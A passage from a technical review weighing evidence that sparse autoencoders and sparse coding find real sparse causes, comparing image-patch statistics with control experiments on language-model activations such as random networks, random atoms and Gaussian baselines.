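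Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAE and its training are the weak point, because the features in their data are linear directions by construction. This is fair for their benchmark. On a real network, an SAE could fail for the same reasons or because the features are not sparse linear directions, and we could not tell which from its scores alone.

### A sparse fit without sparse causes

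SAEs can also appear to succeed when there is little to find. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov and colleagues (2024) generated data from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with $\|\mu\| = 2$. The only hidden cause is which cloud a point belongs to, and the rest is noise in every direction. An ideal dictionary would have two atoms, one for each centre.

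Makelov and colleagues compared the best such dictionary with one whose 1,000 atoms were random points drawn from the same distribution. The larger dictionary had the lower loss for every sparsity penalty they tried. When they trained SAEs with many atoms on these data, the SAEs also converged to solutions with many active atoms.

This is because the noise contributes 100 to the total variance and the distance between the centres contributes only 4. Two atoms along the line through the centres can capture at most 5 of these 104 units, or about 5%. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the noise, which additional atoms can partly reconstruct.

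Makelov and colleagues present this as a case of over-splitting, in which an SAE breaks up one feature into many. The case also shows that a sparse dictionary whose atoms correspond to no causes can achieve a lower SAE loss than the true description. The same could happen with photographs, since the loss used for images also combines reconstruction error and sparsity. A good sparse fit is therefore weak evidence for sparse causes in either field, unless it is clearly better than the fit to comparable data without sparse causes.

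In another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, the causes were real but unequal in strength. Each data point was the sum of one vector from a strong group and one from a weak group. The SAEs easily found an atom for each strong vector but had more trouble with the weak ones. The researchers designed this test after seeing a similar pattern in OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Small. At one location in that model, SAEs found atoms for most names in one grammatical role but for at most 22 of the 216 names in another. The difference in strength between the two groups was modest.

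### Games with a known board

Networks that learn board games are an intermediate case between planted and natural data. Karvonen and colleagues used such networks in 2024 to measure progress in dictionary learning. The networks learn from records of moves, and nobody plants directions in their activations, but the rules determine the position on the board after every move. For chess, Korznikov and colleagues give the example of a feature for "there is a knight on F3". With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, there are 768 facts of this form, and the game guarantees that they are sparse because at most 32 can be true at once.

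This provides a check on the dictionary from outside the activations. If a linear classifier trained on labelled positions can predict the state of a square that no atom tracks, the dictionary has missed something the network represents. An untrained network is a useful control because its activations depend on the moves even though it has learned nothing about the game. Atoms that reveal the board equally well in both networks would not be evidence of learned features.

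But such a test provides little evidence about superposition. A layer with 768 or more dimensions could give each of these facts a perpendicular direction, so a dictionary could recover the whole board from a network that stores no more features than it has dimensions. Knowing the state of the board also doesn't tell us which features the network uses. In the Othello model described earlier, the linear directions represented "my" and "your" stones, not white and black ones. A dictionary that found exactly those directions would score badly on a test for colour.

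## The statistics of image patches and of activations

Experiments with planted causes show what a method recovers when its assumptions hold. To test those assumptions on real data, one can check whether the data have the distribution that a sum of sparse causes would produce. Vision researchers have measured photographs this way for decades, and the results support sparse coding less than its edge-like atoms would suggest. Researchers have measured activations far less, and many of the measurements come from engineers who want to store models in less memory.

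### Heavy tails from almost any filter

A filter multiplies each pixel of a patch by a weight and adds up the results. In papers from 1987 and 1994, the vision scientist David Field argued that filters shaped like the receptive fields of cells in visual cortex respond sparsely to natural scenes, meaning that their outputs are usually near zero and occasionally very large. Sparse causes would explain this. If a patch is a weighted sum of a few atoms, a filter that matches one atom responds weakly unless that atom is active.

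Zoran (2013), in *Natural Image Statistics for Human and Computer Vision*, reports that almost any filter whose weights sum to zero gives a histogram with a narrow peak and heavy tails. If patches were sums of many independent causes, only filters that line up with a few atoms should have heavy tails. Suppose 256 independent Laplace coefficients contribute equally to a patch. A filter with random weights picks up a little of each, so its output would have a kurtosis of about $3 + 3/256$, or 3.01, compared with 6 for a single coefficient and 3 for a Gaussian.

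This calculation is too strict for real photographs. Coarse patterns carry much more of the variance in photographs than fine ones, so a random filter responds mainly to a few atoms. Still, nearly every filter's responses have heavy tails, which suggests a common cause that affects all filters.

### Contrast as a rival explanation

One such cause is local contrast. Neighbouring pixels differ a lot in a patch of sunlit gravel and hardly at all in a patch of cloudy sky. One objection from the 1990s was that this variation alone gives zero-sum filters their heavy tails. Changes in local variance across an image do predict the distribution of these filters' outputs well. Of the filters tested for that objection, the one with the highest kurtosis was the difference between two neighbouring pixels. It also had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio, so high kurtosis is a poor sign that a filter detects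 anything interesting.

Contrast acts like the shared factor that made two Gaussian coefficients heavy-tailed in an earlier example. Write a filter's output as $y = zg$, where $g$ is Gaussian with variance 1 and $z$ is the contrast of the patch. Over all patches, its kurtosis is

$$\frac{3\,\mathbb{E}[z^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[z^2]\big)^2},$$

which is larger than 3 whenever the contrast varies. Suppose $z$ is 1 in 90% of patches and 5 in the other 10%. Then $\mathbb{E}[z^2] = 3.4$ and $\mathbb{E}[z^4] = 63.4$, so the kurtosis is 16.5. The output lies within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero 13% of the time and beyond three standard deviations 2.7% of the time. For a Gaussian the figures are 8% and 0.3%. The calculation involves no sparse causes, only a Gaussian scale mixture, meaning a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random scale.

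The histogram of a single filter's responses cannot distinguish the two explanations, even in principle. A Laplace variable is exactly a Gaussian whose variance follows an exponential distribution, so a Laplace coefficient in sparse coding also has a random scale. In sparse coding each coefficient has its own scale, whereas in the contrast explanation all the coefficients of a patch share one scale, the patch's contrast.

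Comparing the outputs of two filters can reveal this. In the example above, if the outputs are uncorrelated at each contrast, their squares still have a correlation of 0.29, because both tend to be large in high-contrast patches. Independent coefficients would give a correlation of 0. Zoran and Weiss, in *Natural Images, Gaussian Mixtures and Dead Leaves*, list the corresponding pattern among the known properties of photographs. When one filter responds strongly, the output of another varies more, so a plot of one against the other is shaped like a bow tie.

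### Which model best predicts unseen patches

A stricter test compares whole models. Each model assigns a probability density to every possible patch, and the one that gives unseen patches the higher average log density has the better likelihood. Zoran and Weiss made this comparison on 8-by-8 and 16-by-16 pixel patches from the Berkeley Segmentation Database. They subtracted each patch's average brightness and scored the models on about 1,000 patches from separate test images.

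The models compared included independent component analysis (ICA), which here amounts to sparse coding with a complete dictionary and no noise. Computing the likelihood for the overcomplete version requires summing over all the sets of coefficients that could have produced a patch. Zoran and Weiss estimated this sum by sampling, after checking the method on models whose likelihood can be computed exactly. The table shows the main results.

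| Model | How a patch arises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components, Laplace coefficients | Sum of wave-like patterns | Slightly below ICA |
| ICA | Sum of edge-like atoms | Below a mixture of two Gaussians |
| Sparse coding, twice overcomplete | Sum of atoms from a larger dictionary | Slightly below the complete version |
| Gaussian scale mixture | One Gaussian texture times a random contrast | Above a mixture of two Gaussians, below one of 16 |
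| Gaussian mixture, 200 components | Choice of one Gaussian out of 200 | Equal to or above every other model |

Sparse coding is best known for replacing waves that span the whole patch with small, oriented edges. In this comparison, that replacement hardly improved the predictions, as Bethge had already noted in 2006. Doubling the number of atoms made the predictions slightly worse. Zoran and Weiss point out that Lewicki and Olshausen saw the same effect in 1999, and that Berkes, Turner and Sahani saw it later. The comparison therefore does not support overcompleteness in images, though the image model does not need it.

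The best-scoring model generates a patch by picking one component at random and drawing the patch from that component's Gaussian. Every coefficient within a component is active, so the model is not sparse in the sense of having only a few active atoms. Karklin and Lewicki's model, which scores almost as well, also lets the covariance change from patch to patch.

The mixture of 200 components has many more parameters than ICA, but its size alone does not explain its better likelihood. For patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the covariance matrices of a mixture of two contain about 65,000 parameters, almost the same number as ICA's matrix of filters, and this smaller mixture already had a better likelihood than ICA. Its two components contain nearly the same patterns and differ mostly by a constant factor in variance, so a model that mainly separates high from low contrast fit better than one with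 edge-like atoms.

Image patches have structure beyond differences in contrast. Up to about eight or ten components, the mixture mainly adds levels of contrast. Beyond that, it scores higher than the Gaussian scale mixture. Later components describe textures of various scales and orientations, and some of the rarer ones describe boundaries, with most of the variation on one side of an edge. The models ranked in much the same order when Zoran and Weiss used them to remove noise from patches. Patches drawn from the 200-component mixture contained recognisable edges and textures, while those from the scale mixture varied in contrast but had little structure.

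### Edge-like atoms from data that are not sums

To explain why the mixture does so well, Zoran and Weiss built a small version of the dead leaves model. Each patch is randomly either a flat patch or an edge patch. A flat patch is a Gaussian texture multiplied by a random contrast, plus a random brightness. An edge patch joins two flat patches along a straight line, so each pixel comes from only one of them. Given the contrasts and the position of the line, the pixels are jointly Gaussian, so the model is a Gaussian mixture in which each component has a physical interpretation.

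They then trained ICA on these artificial patches. The filters closely resembled those that ICA learns from photographs, even though the patches were not made by adding independent causes. Edge-like atoms are therefore weak evidence that photographs are sums of sparse causes. The atoms do reflect real edges in the half-covered patches, but those edges don't arise from a linear sum.

On the artificial patches, a Gaussian mixture again had a much better likelihood than ICA, principal components or a scale mixture. This partly supports the view that contrast and occlusion together explain the result for photographs. But adding occlusion to a scale mixture improved the prediction of real 8 by 8 patches by only about 0.1 bits per pixel. Over 64 pixels, that makes a typical patch about 80 times as probable, but the model still only matches a Gaussian mixture with 32 components and falls well short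 of one with 200. Zoran and Weiss suggest that real textures vary more than their model allows, or that real boundaries are more complicated than straight lines.

### What a poor likelihood leaves open

A model can predict patches poorly and still have the right atoms. Suppose nature forms each patch as

$$I = z\sum_i a_i\phi_i ,$$

with sparse, independent coefficients $a_i$ and a contrast $z$ that varies from patch to patch. ICA might recover the atoms $\phi_i$ correctly, because the $a_i$ are non-Gaussian even at a fixed contrast. But it would treat the products $za_i$ as independent, which they are not, and would lose to models that include contrast.

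The success of Gaussian mixtures does not rule out sparsity in general, because some sparse models are Gaussian mixtures. If the active coefficients in a sparse sum are Gaussian, then the patch is Gaussian once we know which atoms are active, so the sum is a Gaussian mixture with one component for every possible set of active atoms. Zoran and Weiss observe that many earlier image models are mixtures with an enormous or infinite number of constrained components. Their result counts against the particular constraints in ICA and overcomplete sparse coding.

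Overcomplete dictionaries have also done better on other measures. Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki, in *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture*, learned a few small patterns and repeated them at every position and scale, which let them encode whole images instead of patches. At the same number of bits, a dictionary with a third more atoms than pixels gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 11.9 decibels, compared with 11.2 for a learned complete dictionary and 11.2 and 11.4 for two standard wavelet codes. The overcomplete dictionary's squared error was about 15% lower than the complete dictionary's.

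The gain is real, but Olshausen and colleagues call it modest, and it disappeared at higher compression. They think this happened because their atoms overlap, so rounding the coefficients causes larger errors. Their compression test also differs from a likelihood comparison, because compression uses one good set of coefficients per image, while a likelihood counts all the sets that could have produced it. They did not include a Gaussian mixture in their comparison.

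### Activations one coordinate at a time

Heavy tails matter in quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits, because a few extreme values make the rounding coarser for all the others. Engineering papers do not agree on a single shape for activations. *DartQuant* (2025) took 1,000 samples from each of several language models, found high kurtosis, and modelled the values with a Laplace distribution. *Expected Attention* (2025), on compressing a model's stored context, found that the values entering one kind of layer look roughly Gaussian apart from a few outliers, but it cites earlier work in which values inside the layers looked more Laplacian. *RDQ* (2026) reports that most layers of LLaMA-3-8B fail a test for a Gaussian distribution. A distribution can fail that test without having heavy tails, though, and the paper's example layer has two peaks.

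A nearly Gaussian coordinate would not be evidence against sparse features, because a coordinate can mix many features, and the sparsity would show only along directions that isolate individual features. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) proves that mixing $d$ independent variables evenly shrinks their excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) in proportion to $1/d$. For example, a feature that is 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise has an excess kurtosis of 95, but a coordinate that mixes 10,000 such features with equal strength and random signs has an excess kurtosis of about 0.01.

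Heavy-tailed coordinates would not be good evidence for sparse features either, because activation vectors vary in length. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the first token of a text has an activation vector more than ten times as long as those of other tokens in most layers of GPT-2 Small. If activations were Gaussian and one token in 64 had a vector ten times as long as the rest, then by the formula for contrast every direction would have a kurtosis of about 73, even without sparse features. Real first tokens do not inflate every direction equally, but the example shows how strongly a few long vectors can affect kurtosis.

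Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that extreme values of this kind can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. In one case, a sparse autoencoder explained 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction. If 0.12% of the variance lies elsewhere, a dictionary can miss a third of it and lose only 0.04% of the total. Variation in length can therefore produce heavy tails and also make a dictionary appear successful.

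### A comparison with Gaussian data

Gao and colleagues ran a more useful test, comparing real activations with data that have no sparse features. They trained SAEs of increasing size on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small and on random Gaussian vectors of the same dimension. The Gaussian experiment allowed 32 active atoms per vector. As the number of atoms $n$ increased, the reconstruction error fell roughly as $n^{-0.26}$ for the activations and as $n^{-0.04}$ for the Gaussian data.

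With these exponents, doubling the number of atoms lowers the error by 16% for the activations and by 3% for the Gaussian data. Halving the error would take about 14 times as many atoms for the activations and more than 30 million times as many for the Gaussian data. Activations clearly have some structure that this Gaussian lacks and that a larger dictionary can capture.

Differences in length cannot explain the gap. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation vector to length 1 before training, which is like removing contrast from an image patch. The lengths of Gaussian vectors in 768 dimensions vary by less than 3%, so they don't need rescaling.

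But unequal variance could explain at least part of the difference between the two exponents. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Shi and colleagues describe the Gaussian data as matched in dimension, and nothing suggests that Gao and colleagues also matched the covariance. Suppose a Gaussian's variance lies entirely in 32 of its 768 dimensions. An SAE with 64 atoms, two opposite ones for each of these dimensions, could reconstruct it perfectly with 32 atoms active. That Gaussian contains no sparse features, yet it would be far easier to fit than one spread evenly over all the dimensions. A Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations would be a better control, and the difference might then be smaller.

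Clusters could also cause the difference. The steeper exponent is evidence that activations are not evenly spread Gaussian noise, but it does not show that they are sums of sparse features or that features outnumber dimensions.

### The error that larger dictionaries leave

Gao and colleagues found that a power law fitted their results much better with a constant added, a floor below which the error would not fall. Their formula for GPT-4 puts the floor at about 20% of the variance with 32 active atoms and about 18% with 128. With 16 million atoms and 32 active, the floor would account for about two thirds of the remaining error. If activations were exact sums of sparse features, one might instead expect the error to keep falling until the dictionary contained every feature.

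Results for GPT-2 Small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) depart from a power law in the same way. Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 atoms lowered the error by 18%, but doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 lowered it by only 6%. Under a power law, each doubling would lower the error by the same percentage. However, all the dictionaries received the same amount of training data, so the largest may not have been fully trained.

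The constant cannot be an absolute limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with one active atom could reconstruct everything with zero error if it had enough atoms to cover all directions densely, though such a dictionary would be useless for interpretation. They suggest that activations contain a range of components, some with less structure than others, perhaps down to pure noise. An error that falls as slowly as $n^{-0.04}$ would look almost constant over the sizes anyone can train.

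Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the leftover error in more detail. For one layer of Google's model Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active atoms, Shi and colleagues give their fitted share of unexplained variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

This comes to 0.31 for 16,384 atoms and 0.22 for a million. To account for such a floor, Engels and colleagues propose that an activation vector is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component,

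$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i + \mathrm{Dense}(h).$$

The dense part could be noise, curved features, or anything else that does not lie in a few linear directions. The error of an SAE then comes from the dense part, the features its dictionary has not learned, and its mistakes with the features it has learned.

Engels and colleagues tried to separate these sources by predicting the error vector from the activation vector with a linear map. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. As the dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity, the unpredictable remainder stayed about the same in the middle layers and fell somewhat in other layers. They suspect that the SAE itself introduces most of this remainder. A slower and more thorough search for the coefficients reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and left the remainder almost unchanged.

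One test with known answers used SAE reconstructions as data, since these are sparse sums by construction, and added noise to stand in for the dense component. The estimate of that component had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise. But the method failed on sums of random directions, even with no noise added, so it seems to depend on how the atoms of a real SAE are arranged. The test also assumes part of what is in question, because it treats those atoms as the true features.

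The dense component is thus a plausible modelling assumption, but no one has isolated it in a network. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gao and colleagues, the two most active atoms tracked a token's position in the text and were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, so at least some of what the network represents is not rare. Even a confirmed floor would be weak evidence about superposition. As Shi and colleagues note, no one has derived it from the interference between overlapping features, and a network could have both superposed features and a dense remainder.

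### Predicting a vector's length

Engels and colleagues also tested, without using a dictionary, how well a linear readout of an activation vector predicts its squared length. Suppose the vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each either off or at a fixed strength. If two features have strengths 3 and 4, the squared length is 9, 16 or 25, depending on which are active. A linear readout with weights 3 and 4 along the two directions gives exactly these values. If the vector is instead drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero, no linear readout can predict its squared length at all.

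Engels and colleagues found that a linear readout predicted the squared length of activations almost perfectly in the models they tested, and they take this as encouraging for the linear representation hypothesis. The result is evidence against a Gaussian centred on zero, but activations dominated by a single direction would also produce it. For example, if all the vectors point the same way and their lengths are Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, a linear readout explains 99.5% of the variance in squared length. The study left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which removes the extremely long first-token vectors, but a large component shared by all the remaining tokens could still produce the result.

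### Clusters instead of sums

Clusters could imitate sparse features more closely than varying lengths can. Suppose 1% of tokens belong to a cluster whose centre is away from all the others. A suitable readout would then be 1 for tokens in the cluster and 0 for the rest. It would have the same histogram, and so the same extreme kurtosis, as a feature active on 1% of tokens. An SAE can fit such data too, as the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds showed.

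*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes a mixture as a choice among factors and a sparse sum as several factors present together. If "French" and "question" are additive features, a French question should lie at the sum of the two directions, whereas in a cluster model it could lie anywhere. When properties combine freely, a mixture also needs many more components, since twenty on-off features have about a million combinations and each would need its own. The small test of additivity by Klindt and colleagues favours sums over arbitrary clusters.

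In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted mixtures of up to 32,000 Gaussians to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave each Gaussian a centre and ten main directions of variation, and trained the mixtures to maximise the likelihood of 100 million activations. Some components captured a single word in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as films. In a sample of 670 components, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

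That finding is consistent with real clusters, but also with a continuous or additive structure that the mixture has cut into pieces. Experiments on Gemma suggest that the model also uses information carried by variation within the clusters. When Shafran and colleagues tried to change which continent, country or language the model attributed to a place, the centres alone worked about as well as the full mixture. But for the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres lowered the score from 80% to 39%.

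### A missing contest

A literature search turned up no study that compares models of activations by likelihood, as Zoran and Weiss did for image patches. Shafran and colleagues compare their mixtures with SAEs on interpretability and control of the model, but not on how well each predicts unseen activations.

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, the type used in many image generators, on a billion activations without assuming sparsity. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the diffusion model's samples had a Fréchet distance of 0.53 from real activations, compared with 1.99 for SAE reconstructions and 0.22 for a second set of real activations. But this distance depends only on means and covariances, so a single Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would score nearly as well as the second set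 of real activations. The result therefore doesn't show whether activations have sparse causes.

An SAE cannot be compared with other models by likelihood as it stands, because it returns a reconstruction instead of a probability. Computing a likelihood would require adding a prior over the coefficients and a noise term, as in the Bayesian version of sparse coding, and then estimating the sum over possible coefficients in thousands of dimensions. The alternatives are easier to score. A mixture like that of Shafran and colleagues already assigns a density to every activation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) fits a Student-t distribution, which is a Gaussian with a random scale, to the activations of a two-layer model. It compares distributions with different tail weights, including a Gaussian, by their estimates of how often the model favours rare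 tokens, not by likelihood. The Student-t is a natural counterpart to the contrast model that outperformed ICA on photographs, but it is still unknown whether a sparse sum would outperform it on activations.

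## Dictionaries learned from real images and real activations

Much of the appeal of both kinds of dictionary comes from their atoms. Those learned from photographs resemble edges, and many of those learned from a language model respond to a recognisable subject. Such atoms are evidence for sparse causes or features only if the same procedure gives clearly worse results when the causes or features are absent. Researchers have run such controls in both fields, with more on language models than on photographs.

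### Edges from ten photographs

Olshausen and Field's 1996 experiment used ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. They filtered the photographs to even out the variance of coarse and fine patterns and to remove the finest detail. The algorithm started from 192 random atoms and adjusted them over about 400,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Nearly all the atoms became short striped patterns, each with one orientation, one range of scales and one place in the patch.

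The dictionary had 192 atoms and the patches had 256 pixels, so the edges did not depend on having more causes than pixels. However, the filter left little variance in about half of the 256 dimensions, so the dictionary may still have been overcomplete for the detail that remained.

Training the atoms, which started out random, raised the kurtosis of the coefficients from 7.0 to 20 and lowered their entropy from 4.6 to 4.0 bits per coefficient. After training, the reconstruction error was 10% of the variance of the images.

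Random atoms correspond to nothing in a scene, yet their coefficients were heavy-tailed too. Olshausen and Field attributed this to the sparsity penalty, which shrinks small coefficients whatever the atoms are. Suppose, for example, that the atoms are perpendicular, the data are Gaussian and the penalty is $|a|$. Minimising the cost then moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. If that amount is one standard deviation, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 12, even though the data contain no sparse causes. The figure of 20 should therefore be compared with the 7.0 for random atoms, not the 3 for a Gaussian.

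Another control in the same paper shows that the oriented stripes in some principal components of photographs come from correlations between pairs of pixels. Although these stripes resemble responses to edges, Olshausen and Field got identical-looking components from noise that has no edges. In that noise, every wave-like pattern kept its strength but lost its alignment with the others.

The paper does not report the natural next step, running sparse coding on the same noise. Theory suggests that localised edges would not appear, because once a filter has evened out the variance of nearly Gaussian noise, every rotation of the atoms fits it about equally well.

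### The same shape from other algorithms

In 1997 Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained edge filters by a different method, applying ICA to natural scenes. They looked for filters whose outputs carry as much information as possible after passing through a saturating function. Their objective has no sparsity penalty or reconstruction error term.

The two results are less independent than this suggests, because Bell and Sejnowski's saturating function plays the same role as sparse coding's heavy-tailed prior. Their result shows that learning edge filters doesn't depend on the details of Olshausen and Field's algorithm, but it can't show that photographs are sums of sparse causes, since Zoran and Weiss got similar filters by running ICA on artificial patches that were not such sums.

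A large dictionary of edges also does not necessarily mean that images have many kinds of cause. In *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011) learned a single pattern that could be shifted, rotated and stretched to make every atom in the dictionary. The pattern they learned from 5,000 small photographs of everyday objects was an oriented edge. Transformed copies of this edge reconstructed new images as accurately as an ordinary learned dictionary, with about half as many coefficients.

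Five numbers describe each copy: two for its position, one for its orientation and two for its size. Thousands of atoms may therefore describe one kind of event, a change in brightness along a line. Because there were only 5,000 images to learn from, an ordinary dictionary of 2,000 atoms contained many copies of whole training images, which are not plausible causes.

### What a match with the visual cortex supports

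The 1996 atoms became famous because they resemble the receptive fields of simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges and bars. The average atom responded to a range of scales 1.1 octaves wide and was 1.3 times as long as it was wide. For simple cells, Olshausen and Field give about 1.5 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of about 2.

This evidence supports the idea that the visual cortex describes an image with a small number of active cells. Drawing a conclusion about scenes also requires assuming that evolution and experience fitted the cells to whatever produces images. But sparse activity could have other advantages, such as saving energy, and an animal can use an edge detector whether the edges come from a sum of patterns or from one object hiding another.

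Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, tested whether the rule for combining atoms affects the match. They fitted two models to the same photographs. Both used atoms that are either present or absent and estimated the sparsity and noise from the data. One model added the active atoms, while the other gave each pixel the value of the strongest active atom there.

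Suppose the active atoms are (4, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3, 0). The linear rule gives (4, 7, 3, 0) and the strongest-atom rule gives (4, 4, 3, 0). If the second atom belongs to a nearer object, the correct answer is (4, 3, 3, 0). The strongest-atom rule ignores depth, so it only approximates occlusion, but it never produces a value that neither object contains, such as the 7 from the linear rule.

The occlusion-like and linear models both learned many edge-like atoms. The occlusion-like model also learned a high proportion of round atoms, which have a centre and a surround but no orientation. The linear model learned far fewer round atoms, and standard sparse coding learned fewer still. Recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice contain many round receptive fields, though fewer than the occlusion-like model predicts.

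A linear model doesn't need separate atoms for round spots because it can approximate them by adding two crossed edge patterns. Under the strongest-atom rule, crossed edges never make a spot.

The evidence from the cells is suggestive at best. Bornschein and colleagues mention two earlier linear models that also produced many round fields, although the researchers had set the sparsity by hand in both. On four example patches, the occlusion-like model's best codes left normalised errors of 0.42 to 0.63, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for the linear model.

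In one setting, the occlusion-like model used four or five atoms for an average patch, while the linear model used seven or eight. Both models assumed sparsity and used the same photographs, so the shape and number of the "causes" depended partly on how each model combined them.

### The first dictionaries for language models

Olshausen was also among the first to apply dictionary learning to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In 2021 he and his colleagues found the words that most strongly activated each atom and judged by eye what those words had in common.

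The method spread in 2023, when two groups trained SAEs on small language models. Bricken and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found atoms for DNA sequences and legal language in a one-layer transformer. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found, among other things, separate atoms for apostrophes in different contexts. Templeton and colleagues then extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and described atoms for bias, sycophancy, deception and security flaws in code. Shi and colleagues point out that these examples were selected successes and that Templeton and colleagues expected their dictionaries to miss the great majority of the model's features.

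At that stage, the evidence consisted mostly of atoms that people could describe.

### Descriptions that fit random directions

In 2021, before most of this work, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how easily people find such descriptions. They studied sentence vectors from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer. For each direction, they collected the sentences that activated it most strongly and asked people whether those sentences had anything in common.

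According to Shi and colleagues, the annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 coordinates of the vector and in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions. They found one in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences, so they were not seeing patterns everywhere. The sentences at the far end of any direction tend to lie close together, and neighbouring sentences are often about similar things.

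The patterns also changed with the texts. One coordinate had three confident but incompatible descriptions, one for each of three text collections. A description based on the strongest examples can therefore be accurate for those examples without identifying anything the network represents along that direction.

### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead of the direction. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A further control kept the trained weights but gave every word a new random vector each time it occurred, which destroys the meaning of the input.

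To score the atoms, they had a language model describe each one from examples, then use the description to tell correctly highlighted words from wrongly highlighted ones. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with meaningless inputs scored close to chance. In the smallest models, trained networks scored higher than random ones. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, whose trained one-layer transformer clearly outscored a random one.

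Heap and colleagues offer two possible sources for the apparent sparsity in random networks. It may come from the input, since random weights turn a sparse sum into another sum over the same causes with different atoms, as random compression does in the experiments of Isely and colleagues. Or the network may create it. When Heap and colleagues passed data through a small random network, an SAE could encode the outputs of Gaussian inputs almost as sparsely as the outputs of sparse inputs. They leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

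Text certainly provides some sparsity, because each position holds exactly one of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the Pythia models' vocabulary. The largest model that Heap and colleagues tested has a width of 4,096, so even random weights place about 50,000 rarely active directions in 4,096 dimensions. If token identities count as features, this satisfies $h = Wf$ with more features than dimensions, and an SAE that finds an atom for one token has found something real. But these directions exist without training, so they are not evidence that training packs useful features into a narrow layer.

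The atoms in trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each atom's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from the early layers to the later ones in trained models, but stayed low in random models, where most atoms responded to only one token or a few. The description scores did not reflect this difference, because an atom that responds to one token has a description that is easy to check, such as "the word *river*". Scores did differ in chess, where the rules supply the right answers. Dictionaries from a trained network scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, and those from a random network scored 0.01.

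### SAEs with random atoms

Korznikov and colleagues left the network unchanged and restricted the SAE. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 atoms on activations from the middle of Google's Gemma-2-2B, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the atoms kept their random starting directions. In the second, each atom could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the encoder weights stayed random, so training could adjust only the atoms and the activity thresholds.

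The automated interpretability test again measures how well a description predicts when an atom is active. The reported summary scores are 0.87 for the restricted SAEs and 0.90 for ordinary ones, while guessing would give 0.5. The causal editing test swaps some of the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The reported scores on this test are 0.73 for the restricted SAEs and 0.72 for ordinary ones.

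The version whose atoms could move scored 0.73. The table shows how much difference this makes for JumpReLU SAEs (first row) and BatchTopK SAEs (second row).

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Atoms near random start | Atoms fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

An SAE whose atoms must keep a cosine of 0.8 with their starting directions can still learn a good deal about the activations. An atom of length 1 can keep 0.8 of its starting direction and add 0.6 of any perpendicular direction. Its cosine with that new direction is then 0.6, far higher than expected for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

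The causal editing scores also need a baseline. The score averages how often an edit changes the target fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, fixed random atoms achieve only a third to a half as much as ordinary atoms, though that is surprisingly good for random directions. Shi and colleagues note that in two other layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, both kinds of SAE scored close to 0.5, so the test could not have distinguished them.

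The interpretability result is harder to dismiss, but the encoder partly explains it. The test depends on when an atom is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder can still learn when the atoms are fixed. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of the atoms scored above 0.7. Descriptions of an atom's activity may therefore reveal something about the trained encoder, but they provide little evidence that the network uses the atom's direction.

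A dictionary can also score well because it is large, since some of its tens of thousands of atoms will fit a concept by luck. When a classifier can use only the most relevant atom to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, fixed random atoms and learned atoms both score 0.70 at one sparsity level. When it can use five atoms, ordinary SAEs score 3 to 8% higher than dictionaries of fixed random atoms.

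### A test that random atoms fail

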